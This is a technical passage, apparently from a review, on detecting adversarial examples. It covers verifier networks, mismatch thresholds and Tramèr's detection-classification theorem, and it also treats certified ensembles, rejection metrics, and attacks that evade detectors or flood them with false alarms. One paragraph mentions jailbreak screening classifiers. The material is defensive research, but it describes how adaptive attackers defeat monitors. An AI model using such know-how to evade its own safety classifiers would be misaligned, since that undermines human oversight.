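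These systems screen text rather than detect altered images, so their detection rates are not comparable with those of a two-network detector. But the final false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a hundredth of the usual 5%, shows what one company considers acceptable when each alarm affects a user. With one attack in 10,000 inputs and 90% detection, that rate would give a precision of about 15%.

A second check sometimes removes fewer false alarms. *SIRF* (2026) describes a model that reviews cases flagged by an older system on a commercial platform. Under very cautious thresholds, the model released about 20% of the older system's false alarms. The same reduction in the example would leave 39,996 false alarms and precision below 0.25%.

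The clean inputs that reach a second check are also unusually difficult, since the first check has already misclassified them. A second check that is 98% accurate on ordinary clean images may do much worse on these, especially if it shares the verifier's mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe and a separate classifier agreed less in how they ranked jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A designer can measure how often the second check repeats the verifier's mistakes on clean images by running it only on those the verifier has flagged.

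## Whether any threshold holds against an attacker who knows the verifier

An operator can set a threshold using clean inputs and the harm each kind of error would cause, but the detection rate at that threshold depends on what the attacker knows. Han and colleagues' detector and Falcon both did much worse when the attacker targeted the detector as well as the primary network. Even the verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained for such attacks missed most PGD attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

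Some researchers doubt that any mismatch threshold will hold against an attacker who knows the verifier. Others argue that several networks together can be harder to fool than any one alone, and some have proved this for particular systems.

### Why a looser threshold helps the attacker

An attacker who knows the verifier needs one altered input that the primary network mislabels and whose mismatch score does not exceed the threshold.

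Suppose the score is one minus the verifier's probability for the primary network's label. With a threshold of 0.05, an attack evades detection only if the verifier assigns at least 95% probability to the wrong label. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers that requirement to 10%, so the attack can evade detection even when the verifier assigns the other 90% to the correct label.

An accuracy gap pushes the threshold towards the loose end of this range. In the running example, a 5% limit on false alarms means that most clean mismatches must pass, so the threshold must be at least 0.5. Each confident mistake the verifier makes on clean inputs pushes it higher.

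A loose threshold can still work if the verifier resists attack so well that no permitted change raises the wrong label's score even to 10%. The two sides disagree about whether designers can build such verifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published detection methods and found that attackers who took the detector into account could evade all of them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes later reviews in which adaptive attacks defeated seven of nine defences, and then all thirteen in another group.

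### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

That record does not show that the next detector must fail, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general argument. It proves that a detector that withstands every attack up to a distance ε would yield an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that withstands every attack up to ε/2.

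The theorem treats the primary network, the verifier and the threshold as one system, which either returns the primary network's label or rejects the input. The system is robust at distance ε on a clean input x if it

- accepts x and labels it correctly, and
- either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy of x within distance ε.

Its robust error is the share of clean inputs on which it fails either requirement. Tramèr builds the classifier from this system as follows.

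1. Run the system on the input z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

Suppose the system is robust at distance ε on a clean input x, and an attacker changes x to z, at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts z, it labels z correctly, because z is within ε of x.

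If the system rejects z, the search is certain to find an accepted input, because the system accepts x and x is within ε/2 of z. The search may find an input other than x, but that input is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so it is at most ε from x. Since the system accepts this input, its label must again be correct.

The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input where the detector is robust at ε, so its robust error is no higher than the detector's. Its error on clean inputs is also no higher, because it outputs the same label as the detector on every input the detector accepts.

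Tramèr compares the construction with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver sees a mixed string such as 011 and knows that something went wrong. If noise flips only one, the receiver can also recover the message by choosing the nearer of 000 and 111. Correction therefore works for half as many errors as detection, just as the theorem turns detection at ε into correct classification at ε/2.

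The classifier would be too slow to use, because no known method can efficiently search all the permitted changes to an image when the detector is a neural network. But the construction requires no further training data, which matters because lack of data seems to be the main obstacle to robust classification. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but this accuracy does not carry over to new images. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether extra computation could make up for missing data. If it can't, an excellent detector is as surprising as an excellent classifier at half the distance.

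### How false alarms enter the bound

The theorem counts a rejected clean input as an error, since otherwise a detector could achieve perfect robustness by rejecting everything. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) points out that AmI, a detector from 2018, was tested only on adversarial inputs, so its evaluation could not reveal any false alarms.

Most papers do not report robust error, but Tramèr bounds it using three rates that many of them do report:

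robust error ≤ false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + primary network's error on clean inputs.

The sum may count some inputs twice, so the true robust error may be lower.

Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their CIFAR-10 detector missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks within an L2 distance of 4.0, at a false-alarm rate of at most 20%. The classifier was 95% accurate on clean images. The robust error is then at most 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%, which by the theorem implies a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. Either the detector implied an unreported breakthrough in robust classification, or a stronger attack would beat it.

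Their MNIST results are even harder to believe. They reported missing at most 5% of attacks within a distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that distance could often replace the image with a real image of another digit, which no detector could flag without also flagging clean inputs.

Tramèr applied the same check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best known. *Feature Squeezing*, one of the 12, reported ImageNet results that imply 67% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5, compared with 54% for the best known classifier.

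Classifiers have improved since 2021, so some of these comparisons may have changed, but at least one of the claims still looks implausible. The results reported for a 2018 CIFAR-10 detector imply 81% robust accuracy under an L-infinity limit of 10/255, whereas the leading network on RobustBench reaches only 73.71% under the easier limit of 8/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results against PGD imply only about 27% at 4/255, which is plausible.

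For plain label comparison, the accuracy gap limits robustness even before any attack. In the running example, the two networks are both right on 84% of clean inputs, so the system's robust accuracy can't exceed 84%, however well the verifier resists attack.

The theorem also limits how far a designer can reduce false alarms without losing robustness. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy is right on at most 19% of inputs when the attacker can change each feature by 0.06. So any detector that accepts and correctly labels 99% of clean inputs is robust on at most 19% of inputs when the attacker can change each feature by 0.12. (Tramèr halves the distance at this step instead of doubling it, apparently by mistake.) The pair of classifiers described earlier for that task flags about 5% of clean inputs, and much of its robustness therefore depends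 on those false alarms.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that robust detectors are about as hard to build as robust classifiers at half the distance, not that they are impossible. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a designer can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently.

This detector cannot accept an altered input z that is at most ε from x and has a wrong label. If it did, every input within ε/2 of z would have the same wrong label, including the point halfway between x and z. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, where the robust classifier gives the correct label.

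An option to reject can therefore double the distance that a system withstands, but it causes many false alarms. With this option, the leading RobustBench network would withstand attacks up to 16/255, instead of 8/255, on the same share of images, but it would reject about 20% of clean images despite labelling them correctly. Pairing an ordinary network with a robust verifier does not by itself double the distance, because the guarantee extends only as far as the verifier's own robustness.

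The strongest proven results that Tramèr found closely match the factor of two. One classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

The theorem also concerns the worst possible altered input, whether or not a real attacker could find it. It implies little about an attacker who does not know that a verifier exists, cannot inspect it, or can submit only a few queries. A detector might stop nearly all such attackers without implying anything remarkable about classification. Many of the papers in Tramèr's survey tested only fixed attacks, and he treated their detection rates as estimates of the worst case. The theorem does not contradict a claim limited to attackers who ignore the detector, but the detection rate then depends on the operator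 keeping the verifier secret or restricting access to it.

The theorem does not cover some attacks. Its proof adds two distances, which works for L2 and L-infinity but not for the usual measure of an adversarial patch (an area that the attacker may change without limit). The check also does not work for a paper that reports only an AUC, such as the one by Han and colleagues, because an AUC gives no useful bound on robust error.

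### Certifying several networks together

A defender can answer the sceptics by proving that no permitted change fools all the networks at once. Jonas and Evans (2020) did this in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* for a system that accepts a label only if every network gives it, which with two networks is plain label comparison.

The simplest proof uses a certificate that guarantees one network will keep the correct label for an input under every permitted change. No permitted change can then make all the networks agree on a wrong label for that input.

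Jonas and Evans also found a proof that covers more inputs. They average the networks' raw outputs and certify the average. If the average is higher for the correct label than for a particular wrong one, the same must be true of at least one network's output, so the networks cannot all predict that wrong label. The proof can succeed even when no single network has a certificate.

They tested the method on MNIST, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 10% of its range. To give the networks different strengths, they trained each one to resist changes to particular digits. In the group of ten, for example, one network specialised in images of a 3, so an attack on a 3 would have to fool that specialist as well as the other nine. The table gives results when all the networks must agree.

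| Networks | Certified against attack | Clean inputs rejected | Wrong labels accepted on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, trained on all digits | 72.7% | None | 5.0% |
| Two (even digits, odd digits) | 74.7% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Five (two digits each) | 84.1% | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten (one digit each) | 85.4% | 9.7% | 0.1% |

Jonas and Evans also give counts for the ten networks on 1,000 test images. They certified 853, and the networks correctly labelled another 48 that had no certificate. The system rejected 97 because the networks disagreed, and all ten networks gave the same wrong label to one. These counts total 999, so one image is unaccounted for.

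The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every network. But nearly one clean image in ten raises a false alarm, on a data set where ordinary networks are often more than 99% accurate. The two-network case is the closest to a primary network with a verifier. In that case, accepting a 5% false-alarm rate raises the share of certified images by only two percentage points, although it also removes most of the wrong labels on clean inputs.

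The result easily passes Tramèr's check. It implies a classifier with about 85% robust accuracy when each pixel can change by 5% of its range, whereas an existing MNIST classifier achieved 94% when each pixel could change by 25%. The method's main weakness is scale. Jonas and Evans used networks with only five layers and write that their methods can so far handle only tiny models.

*CEAR* (2026) certifies groups of networks with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and finds the label that the group gives most often. If the method can establish that this label has a probability above 50% under the noise, it returns the label and a distance within which no change to the input can change the label. Otherwise it abstains. Smoothing places few restrictions on network design, but each input can require hundreds or thousands of runs. *Laundering AI Authority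 with Adversarial Examples* also notes that the certified distance is typically smaller than a change that people can see.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* provides a guarantee for a single network. Suppose moving an input by one unit of L2 distance can change one class's lead over another in the network's output by at most 2. An attack of size 0.5 can shift a lead by at most 1. The correct class was ahead on the original image, so the wrong class can end up ahead by no more than 1. Rejecting every input with a lead of 1 or less therefore catches every successful attack of that size, even if the attacker knows the rule, but it also rejects every clean input with a lead that small.

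These false alarms can make the guarantee unusable. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and a limit of 0.5, one version of the detector flagged 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training, which widens the leads on clean images, reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. With a vision transformer and a limit of only 0.1, the method caught every attack tested with 3.6% false alarms.

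The exact rate at which an ordinary network's output can change is too hard to compute, so the method estimates it around each input. The proof applies only where the estimate is high enough. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the detectors rejected every attack tested, but the formal guarantee covered only 62% to 82% of them. A more cautious estimate extends the guarantee to more attacks but raises the false-alarm rate further.

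### Coupled rejection metrics

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add a small second output to the classifier instead of running a separate verifier. They define confidence as the classifier's highest probability and true confidence as its probability for the correct label. When confidence is above 50%, true confidence is also above 50% if the prediction is right and below 50% if it is wrong. Together the two quantities would identify every error among these confident predictions, but computing true confidence requires the correct label.

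Pang and colleagues therefore train the second output, A, to estimate the ratio of true confidence to confidence. Multiplying A by confidence gives an estimate of true confidence, which they call rectified confidence. They prove that rectified confidence is above 50% for correct labels and below 50% for wrong ones if two conditions hold:

- A is within ξ/2 of the true ratio, where ξ is at least 0 and less than 1. (The proof also allows a similar limit on the relative error.)
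- Confidence is greater than 1/(2 − ξ).

For example, let ξ be 0.5, so A may be wrong by up to 0.25 and confidence must exceed 67%. Suppose confidence is 80%. If the label is right, the true ratio is 1, so A is at least 0.75 and rectified confidence is at least 60%. If the label is wrong, the correct label has at most 20% confidence and the true ratio is at most 0.25, so A is at most 0.5 and rectified confidence is at most 40%.

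The proof does not guarantee that A stays accurate on attacked inputs, and an informed attacker would try to make it inaccurate. The system cannot measure A's error in use, because that also requires the correct label. Pang and colleagues show that keeping the error within ξ = 0.1 can be recast as a 20-class classification task, which they expect to be somewhat harder than CIFAR-10's ten-class task. They also acknowledge that only about half of the adversarial inputs in one of their tests met the conditions. Their result is compatible with Tramèr's theorem because most of the difficulty now lies in training a robust A.

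Their experiments show a large gap between the ideal and the learned version. They used PGD to attack adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and set each threshold to reject at most 5% of correctly classified inputs. The table shows accuracy on the attacked inputs that the system accepted.

| Basis for rejection | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| No rejection | 53.58% |
| Confidence | 57.23% |
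| Rectified confidence | 58.39% |
| True confidence (requires the correct label) | 88.75% |

Rectified confidence improves on ordinary confidence by about one percentage point. Pang and colleagues report that it still outperformed other methods when the attacker targeted both outputs.

In another test, an attacker needed an L2 change of 0.87 to fool the classifier alone and 3.28 to fool it while keeping rectified confidence high. This suggests that having to keep rectified confidence high can make an attack much harder. However, an attack counted as successful only if rectified confidence exceeded its training-set median, a threshold that would flag about half of the training images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the attacker would probably need a smaller change.

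### Training a classifier to reject

Robust reject-option learning trains a system to reject inputs that it cannot label reliably under attack. *ATRO* (2020) assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label and a loss of c, between 0 and 1/2, to a rejection. With two possible labels, a random guess has an average loss of 1/2, so rejecting would never be worthwhile if c were higher than that. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) studies which training objectives suit this problem, also with two labels.

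Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, built a practical version of the detector in Tramèr's converse. For each input, their system uses PGD to look for a nearby input with a different label, and rejects the original if it finds one. On CIFAR-10, the system searched within about 1.4/255 of each input. They chose this distance so that it would reject about 5% of the clean images that the network labels correctly.

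They tested this system and several others on CIFAR-10 with a collection of adaptive attacks. The table gives robust accuracy by Tramèr's definition, which counts rejected clean inputs as errors.

| System | Limit of 8/255 | Limit of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network, rejection by nearby labels | 57.1% | 21.9% |
| Same network, rejection by low confidence | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| Rectified confidence | 48.8% | 11.3% |

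These figures are also consistent with the theorem. The best one implies a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the roughly 79% that the best known classifier reached in 2021. A better rejection rule can add about seven points against an informed attacker at the same 5% false-alarm setting, but the system still fails on more than 40% of images at 8/255.

Chen and colleagues also note that an attacker may want to cause alarms, a risk the usual false-alarm rate does not measure. On MNIST, an earlier system called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images, but an attacker could trigger a rejection for 99.3% of the test images by changing each pixel by at most 2% of its range. Such rejections could overload human reviewers or stop a service from working. A two-network detector has a similar weakness if a small change can make the verifier err while the primary network stays right.

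To account for this, Chen and colleagues also count a rejection as an error when the attacker's change is below a chosen size. When they set that size to a tenth of the 8/255 limit, CCAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 27.7% to zero, while their own system's stayed at 57.1%.

More recent work suggests that robust accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a network as a verifier. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many forms of adversarial training and found that several raised accuracy under attack but made the network's uncertainty scores worse at separating mistakes from correct labels, so confident mistakes could pass the threshold. A verifier chosen from RobustBench for its robust accuracy could therefore still produce poor mismatch scores.

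Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that also limits how much an attack can change the network's uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, it improved the balance between accuracy and uncertainty, averaged over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack. But AutoAttack is designed only to cause a wrong label, so the result does not show how well the method would resist an attacker who also tries to keep the uncertainty score below the threshold.
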